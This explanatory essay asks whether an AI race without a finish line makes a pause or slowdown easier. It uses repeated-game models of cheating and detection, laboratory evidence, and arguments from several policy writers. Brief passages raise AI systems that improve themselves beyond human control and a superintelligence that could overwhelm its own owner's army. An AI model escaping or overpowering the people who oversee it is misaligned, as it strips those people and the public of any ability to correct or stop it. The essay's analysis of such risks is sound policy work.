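# Does a race without a finish line make it easier or harder to pause or slow AI development?

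## What an open-ended race is, and the two conclusions drawn from it

The AI race is the competition to build the most capable AI systems. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete for customers, investors and researchers, and the United States competes with China for economic and military power. Since 2023 many researchers, and more recently the heads of some of these companies, have asked for a pause or a slower pace so that safety work can catch up. Opponents usually reply that whoever slows down loses. That reply is strongest if the race has a finish line, a point after which the loser can never recover. Writers on both sides of the argument deny that such a point exists, but they draw opposite conclusions about whether to slow down.

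Prasad and Welch argue in *AI Race*, a 2023 article in the newsletter ChinaTalk, that because the race has no clear endpoint, the United States must stay ahead of China the whole time. In *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026), the law professors Arbel and Tokson also start from the premise that the race has no finish line, but they conclude that regulation, international agreements and a measured pace become possible again.

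American officials mostly talk as if the race has an end. Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026) describes the government as treating AI as a contest with one finish line and one victor. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* says that national security circles place the finish line at the first artificial general intelligence, roughly a system as capable as people across most intellectual work. President Trump has said that "whoever wins AI wins", as quoted in Kumari's *AI slow down* (2026). Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, instead described "a long-term, infinite race" in April 2025, according to Cove's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China is 'right behind' in AI*. That November, he still said it was vital that America win by "racing ahead", according to Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO warns 'China is going to win the AI race'*.

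### Races with and without an end

Prasad and Welch call a race definite if it has a clear finish line, positions before the finish hardly matter, and winning has permanent effects. A marathon is definite. So is a race to colonise the Moon, because a latecomer would find the first colony hard and expensive to dislodge. An indefinite race has no clear finish line, competitors can reverse any win or loss, and relative position matters throughout. Their historical example is the battleship race between Britain and Germany before 1914. They also tell the joke about two hikers and a bear, in which one hiker stops to put on running shoes because he only has to outrun his friend.

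The joke fits their definition less well than they suppose. The slower hiker gets no chance to catch up later, so the joke illustrates a race in which a brief lag can cause a permanent loss, not one in which every loss is reversible.

The two kinds of race are best defined without assuming how much a lag hurts. An open-ended race is a competition in which no achievement settles who has won, so competitors can lose and regain the lead indefinitely. In a race with an end, the first competitor to reach a certain achievement gains an advantage that rivals cannot undo. Prasad and Welch's remaining trait, that being ahead matters at each moment, may hold in some open-ended races and not in others. Most of the disagreement with Arbel and Tokson is about whether it holds for AI.

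### How the same premise leads to opposite advice

Prasad and Welch argue that no single achievement will settle the AI contest between the United States and China, so what counts is where each country stands at any given time. If America paused and China drew level or moved ahead, and Chinese leaders expected to lose that position once American work resumed, they might decide that if they were ever going to move against Taiwan, they should do it now. Prasad and Welch call this pressure "temporal claustrophobia", a term they take from Nick Mulder of Cornell University. His examples are the Chinese Nationalists who in 1937 preferred to fight Japan before it grew stronger, and the Japanese leaders who saw a window for attacking the United States in late 1941. Regaining the lead in AI a year later would not undo a war over Taiwan, so Prasad and Welch conclude that no moment is safe for stopping,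 even if American firms are the first to build AI that transforms the economy.

In this argument, a government hurries because it expects any lead to be temporary. If it expected to stay ahead permanently, it would have no reason to hurry.

They also argue that if China developed transformative AI before the United States, the gap in national income could increase exponentially. This is hard to reconcile with their first argument. A laggard would have little hope of closing a gap that kept widening like that, so the race would seem to have an end.

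Arbel and Tokson argue that a leader could make its lead permanent only by disabling its rival. It would have to conquer the rival, destroy its ability to do AI research and then monitor it continually, or threaten annihilation credibly enough to force lasting subordination. Otherwise, they expect the rival to catch up, because knowledge about AI leaks through published papers, poached researchers, copying and theft. Temporary leadership therefore brings "only minimal rewards". They think an American lead is still worth having, but in the same way as a lead in any other competitive industry. Governments routinely weigh such leads against safety when they regulate medicines, chemicals or cars, and could do the same with AI. Arbel and Tokson do not expect this to stall development. Companies would keep competing, with more time to test their systems.

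In both accounts, leads are temporary. The accounts differ over how much harm a lag does. One harm is that a country loses sales, influence and some military strength while it is behind, though these losses stop growing once it catches up. The other is the risk that the leader uses that time to do something that catching up cannot repair. Arbel and Tokson's evidence about leaky knowledge concerns how long a lag lasts. That matters mostly for the first harm, because a war can start even during a short lag.

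Arbel and Tokson also look at the race mainly from the leader's position. They ask what America would gain by winning, and they reject using a superweapon against a peaceful competitor as a catastrophe and an abomination. Prasad and Welch worry about a rival that might be willing to use one. A country that would gain very little from leading could still lose a great deal by falling behind. Arbel and Tokson partly answer this worry by arguing that even radically advanced AI might fail to neutralise a nuclear deterrent, since many of the weapons systems are not networked. That ought to protect a lagging America as much as a lagging China. It is less reassuring about Taiwan, which China could attack without disabling any American warheads.

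Prasad and Welch's history does not fully support them either. They cite the Second World War to show that economic scale decides long wars. Germany and Japan began with better weapons and operations, but Allied production overwhelmed them. An early technological lead did not win the war, though it was enough to overrun neighbours in the meantime, which is the kind of harm Prasad and Welch have in mind. Mulder's cases concern a country's strength as a whole, and Prasad and Welch offer no case in which a short lead in a single technology tempted a government into war. Prasad and Welch's advice to be ahead at all times also cannot work for both countries at once, because every recovery by one would be an emergency for the other. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) makes the related objection that racing makes opponents more likely to race too.

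Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, puts the harm of a lag at the far end of the scale. He said in September 2026 that if China pulled away on AI, "then nothing else would matter" (The Straits Times, *US' Bessent warns 'nothing would matter' if China wins the AI race*). Anyone who thinks a lag would be that harmful will refuse to risk one, whether or not the race has an end.

Prasad and Welch, and Arbel and Tokson, each name a condition that would overturn their own conclusion. Prasad and Welch want the United States to extend its lead "unless existential safety concerns regarding AI development become overwhelming". Arbel and Tokson allow that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with less and less human involvement, might produce a durable lead. They doubt it, because they expect diminishing returns and bottlenecks in hardware and electricity. Neither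 condition is remote any longer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote that recursive self-improvement was starting to happen across the industry and could outrun human control if left unchecked. He concluded that frontier AI development must be paced.

Adler (2025), a former OpenAI researcher, takes another position in *Contain and Verify*. He agrees that getting to powerful AI first would not end the contest, and infers that each country needs the other never to reach certain capabilities, such as AI that could disrupt nuclear command and control even a small percentage of the time. Both would therefore gain from mutual limits, provided they had verification, a way to check that the other is keeping the agreement. One can also argue for cooperation while believing that the race has a finish line. Another Lawfare article grants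 that the winner may dominate the loser, but points out that when two countries are nearly level, each has to take seriously the prospect of losing. If they are averse to that risk, they should be less willing to race.

### Pause, slowing and restraint

Restraint is any deliberate choice not to develop something as fast or as far as one could. It includes bans, caps, pauses and slowing. A pause halts a defined kind of development for a set time or until a stated condition is met. The 2023 open letter that Prasad and Welch were answering called for a pause of at least six months on training any system more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4.

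Slowing, or pacing, means continuing development at a deliberately lower rate. Amodei says that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress"; companies would take the time to make their models safe and let outside evaluators confirm it. Anthropic has since adopted a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model (one among the most capable at the time) to improve the next. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, notes that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Rodriguez points out in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that neither a pause nor slowing need take existing products away from anyone. A pause risks a greater lag, because stopping for six months gives an equal rival six months to advance, while waiting two weeks per model gives it much less.

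Restraint is unilateral when one competitor holds back alone, and coordinated when several agree to hold back. People confuse the two so often that the blogger Scott Alexander wrote a mock dialogue about it, *Every Debate On Pausing AI* (2026), in which one speaker keeps proposing a verified agreement with China and the other keeps arguing against a pause by America alone. Prasad and Welch's Taiwan scenario is also an argument against a unilateral pause, because in it America stops while China carries on. If both stopped, neither would fall behind unless one of them cheated.

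Recent models of the race support the distinction. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models the United States and China, a government that holds back alone is exposed to foreign progress, whereas mutual restraint lowers both the risk of catastrophe and the cost of development without changing either country's share of strategic control. Companies face a milder version of the same problem. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) finds that when one lab cuts its research to the share that a common rule would set, its rivals also slow down, but not as much as they would under the rule. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of AI companies signed a letter, reprinted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, saying that companies and countries are under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally. They asked the US government to support work on the tools for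 slowing down together.

Some proposals fall between the two. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defends a pause that one company begins alone and ends if the others fail to follow. The company would fall behind by no more than the time it waits for them to respond. Under Amodei's plan, Anthropic first lets in outside evaluators on its own, companies in democratic countries then agree on common limits, and finally their governments try to reach terms with authoritarian ones.

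### Six claims about open-ended races

Whether the lack of a finish line makes restraint easier or harder depends on several narrower claims, which can be tested against past agreements and pauses. Three of them give reasons why it would make restraint easier.

1. A competitor that falls behind can catch up. If so, the price of a pause is a temporary lag, and a government or company can weigh that price against the safety it buys. The thing to look for in each case is whether those who stopped got back to the front, and how long it took them.
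2. Each side can punish the other's cheating later. In a race with an end, a cheat who finishes first is beyond punishment; without an end, the cheat still has to live with the victim. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, gives the example of spy satellites, which two states might leave alone because each could shoot down the other's in reply. For AI, *Agreements Have a Clock* attaches a condition: the victim must still have time to answer a secret advance. That depends on the detection delay, the time between a breach and its discovery.
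3. Endless cost gives both sides a reason to cap the race. Competitors who spend more each year merely to stay level could agree to spend less and keep the same relative positions. In a race with an end they can tell themselves that the bill will stop at the finish.

The other three make it a hindrance.

4. Falling behind is dangerous at every moment. This is Prasad and Welch's claim about countries, and companies act on something like it. Rodriguez cites OpenAI's 2025 safety framework, under which the company might relax its own requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable ones. The claim is compatible with the possibility of catching up, since a lag can be both short and ruinous.
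5. Limits displace competition, and the parties must renegotiate them for ever. Displacement is the movement of competition from what an agreement limits to what it leaves free. The 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water left underground tests alone, because, as The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* (2026) notes, nobody could detect them from a distance. An agreement to stop short of one decisive achievement has one thing to guard. Arbel and Tokson describe AI as a competition in cost, speed and reliability as well as raw capability, which leaves a great many places for rivals to go.
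6. Terms that will last are worth fighting over, so bargaining stalls. Fearon's point is that the long future which makes an agreement easier to enforce also rewards each state for holding out for a better one. A country that expects to live under a cap on computing power for thirty years has more reason to haggle over its level than one that expects the cap to lapse next year. If he is right, governments may fail to agree on a pause even when each trusts the other to keep it.

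## What game theory predicts when a race has no last round

Two of these claims come from the theory of repeated games, which studies how people behave when they face the same choice many times. They are the claims that a victim can punish cheating later and that a long future makes bargaining harder. The theory's standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. In a technology race, two competitors each decide whether to hold back or race in every round, which might be a year or one generation of AI models. The table gives one competitor's payoff per round. The sizes of the payoffs are illustrative, since only their order makes the game a prisoner's dilemma.

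| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Competitor holds back | R = 3 (reward) | S = 0 (sucker's payoff) |
| Competitor races | T = 5 (temptation) | P = 1 (punishment) |

In a single round, each side scores higher by racing, whatever its rival does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if the rival doesn't race, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival does. So both race and get 1 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if neither raced.

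### With and without a last round

Suppose both sides know that there will be exactly ten rounds. Both race in round ten, because nobody can punish a cheat afterwards. In round nine, each side knows that the other will race in round ten whatever happens now, so holding back gains neither side anything and both race then too. The same reasoning applies to round eight and every earlier round, so both race from the start, even if the game has a thousand rounds.

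Without a known last round, this argument has nowhere to start. Each competitor can then follow what game theorists call a grim trigger: hold back until the rival races, then race for ever. Whether the threat works depends on how much the future matters. Let δ, the discount factor, be the weight of a payoff one round from now relative to the same payoff today. Holding back for ever is worth 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + …, which adds up to 3/(1−δ). Racing now brings 5 once and 1 in each later round, or 5 + δ/(1−δ). Holding back is at least as good when

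δ ≥ (T−R)/(T−P) = 2/4 = 0.5.

The fraction's numerator is what a competitor gains in the round when it cheats, and the denominator is how far its payoff falls once the punishment begins. A competitor that gives the next round at least half the weight of the current one has no reason to cheat first.

Racing in every round remains an equilibrium, however patient the players are, because nobody gains by holding back against a rival that always races. Removing the last round makes restraint possible but does not guarantee it.

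A race can also have a last round without anyone knowing when it will come. Fearon gives the unravelling argument little practical importance because it can fail under small changes to the game, such as uncertainty about which round is the last. A government may believe that the AI race has a finish line without knowing when someone will cross it.

### When cheating goes unnoticed

The threshold of 0.5 applies if the victim responds in the next round. If the cheat instead races for k rounds before the victim finds out and responds, it collects 5 in each of those rounds and 1 in each round afterwards. Its average payoff per round, with later rounds weighted less, is 5(1−δᵏ) + δᵏ, compared with 3 for holding back. Holding back is at least as good as cheating when δᵏ ≥ 0.5. This requires δ to be at least 0.71 with a delay of two rounds and 0.84 with a delay of four.

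Fearon derives the same condition in continuous time. The rate at which governments discount the future, multiplied by the detection delay, must stay below a limit that depends on the payoffs. With the payoffs above, the limit is about 0.69. Halving the delay therefore helps an agreement as much as halving the discount rate, and inspectors can probably do more about the delay. For AI, the delay would depend largely on how closely each side could monitor the other's computing power.

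### When the race might end at any time

Now suppose the race ends for good with probability h after each round, whatever the competitors do. They then value a payoff in the next round less, both because they are impatient, which a factor β captures, and because that round may never come. The combined discount factor is δ = β(1−h). With β = 0.95, δ is 0.855 if h is 10% and 0.665 if h is 30%.

If the race has a 10% chance of ending each round, restraint survives a detection delay of up to four rounds, because 0.855⁴ is 0.53. At 30%, it survives a delay of one round but not two, because 0.665² is only 0.44. If the race has no chance of ending, restraint survives a delay of up to thirteen rounds. Above about 47% per round, even the quickest detection is too slow to sustain restraint.

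So far, the end of the race has only been the point where it stops. People who believe in a finish line usually expect a prize there, and expect a side that races in secret to be more likely to win it. Let X be the cheat's expected gain from the prize, which is the increase in its chance of winning multiplied by the size of the prize. If cheating raises that chance from a half to three quarters, X is a quarter of the prize. We assume that the victim responds after one round, and that the two sides have equal chances again once both are racing.

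At h = 0.1, the calculation goes like this:

- Cheating gains 2 at once (5 instead of 3).
- It then costs 2 in every later round (1 instead of 3). Weighted by δ, that stream is worth 2 × 0.855/0.145, or about 11.8.
- The cheat is therefore 9.8 worse off before counting the prize.
- The prize matters only if the race ends in the round of cheating, a 10% chance, and it arrives one round later. Its present value is 0.95 × 0.1 × X.
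- Restraint survives as long as 0.095X is no more than 9.8, so X can be as large as 103.

At h = 0.3 the later losses are worth only 4.0, which leaves 2.0 to outweigh the prize. The prize is also three times as likely to be awarded in that round, so restraint holds only if X is below about 7. An unbroken agreement is worth 20.7 to each side at h = 0.1 and 9.0 at h = 0.3. Restraint can therefore withstand an extra prize about five times as valuable as the agreement when the end is fairly distant (h = 0.1), but a prize worth less than the agreement is enough to break it when the end is close (h = 0.3).

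Slow detection makes this much worse, because it delays the punishment and gives the cheater more rounds in which the race might end while it is ahead.

| Chance of ending per round | Longest delay that restraint survives, with no prize | Largest extra prize, delay of 1 round | Delay of 2 rounds | Delay of 4 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4 rounds | 103 | 36 | 3 |
| 30% | 1 round | 7 | none | none |

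So restraint is possible even when the race has a finish line, and a distant finish line barely affects it. Restraint depends on how likely the race is to end before a victim could respond, and on how much cheating improves the odds of winning. The figures also assume that racing does not change h. If racing brings the end closer, as recursive self-improvement might, a large prize would tempt a cheat more than the table suggests.

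### When a lead carries over

The weakest assumption here is that the competitors start every round level. After the victim responds, both get 1, as if the cheating had never happened. That suits a tariff war better than a technology race, because a company that has secretly trained a better model still has it when its rival finds out.

Suppose the cheat keeps enough of its lead to get 2 rather than 1 in each round of open racing. The threshold for δ rises from 0.5 to (5−3)/(5−2), or 0.67. With a 10% chance of ending per round, restraint now holds with a detection delay of up to two rounds instead of four, or an extra prize of up to 41 instead of 103. With a 30% chance, δ is 0.665, just below the threshold, so restraint fails even with the quickest detection and no prize. If the lead let the cheat get 3 per round in the open race, as much as under the agreement, no threat to resume racing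 could deter it.

How long the lead lasts therefore affects both the punishment for cheating and how much a side loses by pausing. The threshold is 0.56 if the cheat gets 2 for a single round and then falls back to 1, and 0.62 if the advantage lasts three rounds. If knowledge about AI leaks as readily as Arbel and Tokson expect, a side gains less by racing in secret, and an agreement is easier to keep.

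### What people do in experiments

Dal Bó's *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (2005) tested whether people respond to the lack of a last round or merely to a longer game. In the experiment, 390 UCLA undergraduates played prisoner's dilemmas for money. In half of the sessions, one participant rolled a four-sided die after each round to decide whether the game went on. The chance of continuing was zero, a half or three quarters. In the other sessions, the games lasted exactly one, two or four rounds, the average lengths that those chances produce. No pair met in more than one game, so nobody could punish a partner in a later game.

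Leaving out the first three games of each treatment, in which people were still learning, participants cooperated about 9% of the time when there was no chance of another round. They did so 27% of the time at a chance of one half, and 37% at three quarters. Games with a known end went differently from games of the same expected length without one:

| Share cooperating | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
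|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly four rounds | 35% | 22% | 19% | 11% |
| Four rounds on average, ended by die | 46% | 41% | 39% | 35% |

By the last round of the fixed-length games, people behaved much as they did in single-round games. But a third of them still cooperated in round one, when the theory predicts that no one would.

Dal Bó also compared two similar sets of payoffs, for which the formula (T−R)/(T−P) gives thresholds of 0.54 and 0.45. When the chance of continuing was one half, which is below the first threshold but above the second, both players cooperated in 3% of rounds with the first set and 19% with the second. These results are good support for the formula as a condition for restraint, but they give little reason to predict restraint whenever the condition is met. Even at a continuation chance of three quarters, well above both thresholds, both players cooperated in only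 about a quarter of rounds.

Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled 15 such studies, with 2,415 participants. By their seventh game, 49% of participants cooperated in the first round where the theory allows cooperation, compared with 14% where it does not. But the results varied widely between treatments in ways the threshold could not explain. One cause is the sucker's payoff, S, which a player gets for cooperating while the rival defects, and which is not in the threshold formula. A player who is sure that the rival is following a grim trigger can ignore S, but one who is unsure has to take it into account.

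Under a stricter test, holding back must still be the better bet when the rival is as likely to race throughout as to follow a grim trigger. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, this raises the threshold for δ from 0.5 to 0.6. A competitor also needs more confidence in its rival when the race is more likely to end soon. If the race has a 10% chance of ending each round, the competitor should hold back if it sees at least a 9% chance that its rival will too, but if the chance of ending is 30%, that minimum rises to 34%.

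Prasad and Welch warn that falling behind is dangerous at every moment, which in these terms means that S is very low. If S is −10 instead of 0, the original threshold stays at 0.5, but the confidence needed rises to 53% when the chance of ending is 10%, and to 85% when it is 30%. Dal Bó and Fréchette report that hardly anyone cooperated in one laboratory treatment where cooperation was an equilibrium but the sucker's payoff was extremely low. An open-ended race may therefore allow an agreement that neither side would want to break, yet neither may trust the other enough to begin.

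### Agreeing on the terms

Repeated games of this kind allow only one possible agreement. Real governments have to choose among many, and Fearon's model adds that step. Two states first choose between two deals, each favoring a different state. Each holds out, even though having no agreement hurts both, until one gives in. They start playing the repeated prisoner's dilemma only after that.

The expected time until one side gives in is the difference in value between the two deals, divided by the discount rate and by a term that grows with the cost of having no agreement. In Fearon's example, winning the argument is worth 20% more than conceding it, and leaders discount the future by 10% a year. The average wait is then a year, and the chance of agreement within the first year is about 63%. If leaders discount by only 5%, the average wait rises to two years and the chance of agreement in the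 first year falls to 39%. As the discount rate approaches zero, the wait grows without limit, partly because patient governments mind a lost year less.

If the race is likely to end, an agreement to slow down is harder to enforce, because the threat of later punishment is weaker, but easier to reach, because each side has less to gain by holding out for better terms. Short pauses should therefore be easier to agree on than permanent caps, unless both sides expect to keep renewing the pause for decades.

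These waits come from the model's slowest equilibrium, and they depend on states having only two deals to choose from. If states could propose any compromise and knew exactly what the other would accept, then in standard bargaining theory they would agree at once. Long delays can return when each state is unsure how badly the other needs a deal, because a state can then hold out to prove that it can wait. Fearon does not claim that theory settles which case is typical.

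Fearon's evidence is suggestive. In June 1955 John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state, wrote that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely, and that the bargaining power this gave the United States "should not be cheaply relinquished". Dulles thought the arms race was costly but still preferred to wait for better terms. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks, governments made the decisive concessions in May 1967, just before the American negotiators' authority from Congress ran out. Fearon warns against reading too much into such cases, because governments seldom negotiate seriously over agreements they expect to be unable to enforce. The record of negotiations may therefore overstate the importance of haggling and understate the importance of fear of cheating.

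In theory, lopsided agreements between states that would suffer equally without a deal are harder to enforce than even ones, because the side with the worse terms gains less from keeping them. A freeze that leaves one country permanently behind would have this problem from the start.

### How hard competitors run when nobody holds back

The punishment for cheating is a return to open racing, so its severity depends on what open racing is like. Economists have studied this mostly through companies competing to innovate. In races with an end, the pace tends to depend on how close the competitors are. Grossman and Shapiro (1987), in *Dynamic R&D Competition*, model a two-stage patent race and find that the leader works harder than the follower, and that both speed up if the follower catches up. Rasmusen (1989), in *A Theory of Rivalry*, gets similar results for a contest with a fixed number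 of periods and a final prize. He explains that catching up is less attractive because a follower who draws level also enters an expensive neck-and-neck fight. *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* reports laboratory races towards a fixed target, in which tied players likewise made the most effort and followers the least.

*Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (Harris and Vickers, 1985) shows that the eventual winner of a race to a finishing line often behaves exactly as if it had no rival. A clear leader could therefore take extra time over safety without worrying much about being overtaken.

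In *A Perpetual Race to Stay Ahead*, Hörner (2004) models an endless race in which two firms innovate repeatedly and only the gap between them matters. Competition in this model is generally not fiercest when the firms are closest. A firm invests when it is far enough ahead to put its rival out of reach for a long time. It also invests when it is behind, both to regain the lead and to keep the rival from getting away.

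Hörner's model only partly supports either side of the argument about AI. Followers in the model keep trying, which supports Arbel and Tokson's view that leads are temporary. But leaders try to make their leads durable, and followers compete partly because they fear the leaders will succeed. A race with no finish line can still have stretches in which falling further behind is much worse than being a little behind. The firms respond only to the gap between them, not to broken promises, so the model describes the race that an agreement would replace and can't be used to determine whether an agreement could hold.

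*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the opposite extreme, an AI race that happens once. Each team has a level of skill and chooses how much safety to give up for speed. The team with the highest value of skill minus safety builds the first powerful AI. That AI succeeds with a probability equal to the winner's level of safety, and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. Teams can't punish a reckless rival in a later round, so only the fear of disaster holds anyone back.

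If no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself, each chooses a safety level of μ/(en), capped at 1. Here n is the number of teams, μ is how much skill matters compared with risk-taking, and e is enmity, which is 1 when a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When μ and e are both 1, the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. If e is halved to 0.5, the chance with two teams falls to zero. These numbers are only illustrative, but the risk in this model depends strongly on how much a team thinks it would lose by coming second.

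Information about rivals also has a different effect when a race has only one round. With two teams and the same settings, letting each see the other's skill raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 67%, because a team that knows its rival is close behind cuts corners. In a repeated race, agreements depend on each side learning quickly what the other has done. Evidence that a rival is keeping its promise supports restraint, but an inspection could also reveal how close the rival is to winning, which may undermine restraint.

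### When the prize may kill the winner

Grace (2022) argues in *Let's think about slowing down AI* that the prisoner's dilemma may be the wrong model for the AI race. In a prisoner's dilemma, racing is the best choice whatever the rival does, but that no longer holds if building powerful AI is likely enough to kill everyone, including its builders.

She compares three games. An ordinary arms race is a prisoner's dilemma in which building costs 1 and whoever builds alone takes everything the other has, worth 10. In a "suicide race", any building at all destroys everyone's 10, so nobody has a reason to build even if the rival does. In the third game, any building has a 50% chance of causing that destruction, and each player does best by doing whatever the other does. Building alone brings an average of −1, against 0 if neither builds, but if the rival is building anyway, joining in brings −6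 and holding back brings −10.

The boundaries between these games follow from her payoffs. Below a 45% risk of destruction, building is the better choice whatever the rival does, and the game is still a prisoner's dilemma. Above 90%, holding back is always better. From 45% to 90%, both sides can hold back without the threat of later punishment, so it makes no difference whether the race has a last round. But each side must be confident enough that the other will hold back, which at a 50% risk means being at least 80% sure.

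Few people put the risk that high. Grace reports that the median AI researcher in surveys gave a 5–10% chance of human extinction. With her payoffs, that is well within the range where the race is a prisoner's dilemma. But she counts extinction as no worse than losing to the rival, and she says her numbers are made up. If extinction is ten times as bad as losing, building alone stops being worthwhile at a risk of about 8%. Two governments that agree on the risk may therefore be playing different games if they disagree about how much worse extinction is than losing.

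An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that even a high risk would not stop the United States and China, because in a winner-takes-all race everyone bears the danger but only the winner gets the prize. On this view, both race rather than accept "guaranteed defeat". Grace's game supports this as long as the rival is certain to build. The risk then exists whether or not a government joins the race, and building remains the better choice up to a 90% risk, however terrible extinction would be. But defeat is guaranteed only if the rival builds. If the rival would stop too, a government that kept building would be creating the danger itself. The disagreement is mostly about what each government expects the other to do, which talks and inspections could change.

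Grace also gives an example in which holding back is best even against a rival that races as fast as it can. One side can put all its effort into safety, which cuts its chance of finishing first from 50% to zero, but half the benefit of that work reaches the rival. Although the chance of doom from unsafe AI is only 7%, and the rival is somewhat more likely to misuse a victory, the best choice is still to put everything into safety, because a safer AI built by the rival is worth more than an even chance of building an unsafe one first. Grace does not think much of the model, and the answer changes with plausible changes in the numbers. The answer depends most on whether the rival uses the safety work it gets.

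## Whether the AI race has an end

An agreement to slow down is easier to sustain if the race is unlikely to end before the parties can detect cheating. Nobody can measure that likelihood, so people infer it from how they expect AI to affect AI research. Some expect one competitor to gain a permanent lead, some expect the lead to keep passing between competitors, and others expect the race to end with nobody in control of the winning system.

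### A lead that becomes permanent

On 29 September 2026, according to the news agency IANS, President Trump said of the AI race with China, "You're going to have a winner and a loser", and added that there would probably be no second place. He spoke at the White House on the day he and the heads of several AI companies signed an accord on safety controls and outside audits. His belief in a finish line evidently didn't stop him from endorsing safeguards, though the accord doesn't limit how fast companies can develop AI.

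The usual argument for a permanent winner relies on recursive self-improvement. A company builds a model that does AI research as well as its own staff, and runs thousands of copies. The copies find better ways to train models, so the next model is a better researcher and finds further improvements sooner. A rival that starts the same process a few months later may find that the leader is already several generations ahead. At some point the leader may have a decisive advantage, meaning a lead large enough to let it stop rivals from ever catching up.

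Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the military version of this argument in 2024. He predicted that superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at almost everything, would be decisive in war and that "those who have it will wield complete dominance over those who don't". *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) quotes him as the clearest example of the assumption behind a race.

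Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, rejects the idea of a finish line but describes a lasting lead that would have much the same effect. A company with more computing power can run more experiments, so it discovers more improvements to its algorithms. Anthropic expects this effect to grow as models take over the research, until an advantage in chips becomes "a durable lead in AI itself". It cites an analysis that puts Huawei's total production of computing power at 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Anthropic thinks the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if it closes the loopholes in its export controls and stops Chinese companies from copying American models.

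That would be a long lead for this industry, but not a permanent one. In Anthropic's favourable scenario, China gets the equivalent of America's 2028 models in 2029 or 2030. The lead is decisive only if America can use it to do something that China can't later reverse, or if the gap keeps growing. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in tighter controls, since they would hold back some of its competitors.

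### Why leads have been short so far

Arbel and Tokson argue that the AI race has no end because knowledge about AI has spread so quickly. In 2017 Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and OpenAI, then a small lab, used it to overtake Google. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI said little about its methods, but the release proved that the approach worked at scale, and competitors shifted their efforts to it. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later.

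Competitors can also learn from a model by distillation, training another model on its outputs. Arbel and Tokson cite Anthropic's finding that three Chinese companies used roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its models. Meta, in turn, reportedly set up teams to reverse-engineer DeepSeek's techniques after R1 came out. Arbel and Tokson conclude that a leader that speeds up will often speed up its pursuers too.

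Arbel and Tokson admit two strong counterexamples. Companies and countries have kept leads for decades in stealth aircraft and in extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the finest circuits on chips. Those leads depend on factories, enormous investment and manufacturing skill that is hard to write down. They think AI advances are much easier to copy.

The lithography example weakens Arbel and Tokson's argument more than they admit, because AI companies need the chips this equipment makes. Anthropic argues that without it, Chinese chipmakers can't match American and allied production in quantity or quality. Arbel and Tokson reply that o1 moved the contest from chips to algorithms, where Chinese labs could innovate, but Anthropic points out that finding better algorithms also takes a lot of computing power. The evidence so far is consistent with ideas spreading within months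 and manufacturing capacity hardly spreading at all.

Most of these leaks also depend on companies releasing their models. A company that used its best model only for its own research would give competitors no outputs to copy and no public proof that a new method worked. Competitors could still steal from it or recruit its staff. Katzke and Futerman doubt that any project could keep its secrets from a determined government, and note that even the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, leaked key information to the Soviet Union. Successful spying lets a rival keep pace, and Katzke and Futerman think a rival whose spies fail may attack the project instead.

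### A race that everyone loses

Katzke and Futerman accept for the sake of argument that the first country to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, but they argue that this would require an extremely rapid leap in progress. If progress were gradual, other countries would see the outcome coming and could interfere, and they would be copying the leader's methods in the meantime. Even after a rapid leap, the leading country would have to neutralise its rivals' nuclear weapons.

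A leap that fast would make the race worth winning, but it would also make winning more dangerous. Researchers would have very little time to work out how to control each new system. Methods that worked on one generation might fail on another that was orders of magnitude more capable, and racing governments would be tempted to move people from control research to capability research. Losing control would also do the most harm after such a leap, because a system that could overwhelm every foreign army could overwhelm its owner's army as well.

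This is a good reply to anyone who wants to race for dominance, but it can't establish how large the danger is, and Katzke and Futerman take no position on that. They describe a case in which racing makes sense. In it, an American government sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build one if America doesn't. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it builds. The same government would hold back if inspections convinced it that the chance of a Chinese project was below 10%.

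Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma. As in Grace's game with a 50% risk of destruction, each side does best by copying the other. In their example, each side gets 10 if neither races and 1 if both do. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a government should hold back if it sees more than about an 11% chance that its rival will too, compared with 80% in Grace's game. Both sets of payoffs are made up, so the exact thresholds matter less than how heavily the required trust depends on how bad it would be to hold back alone.

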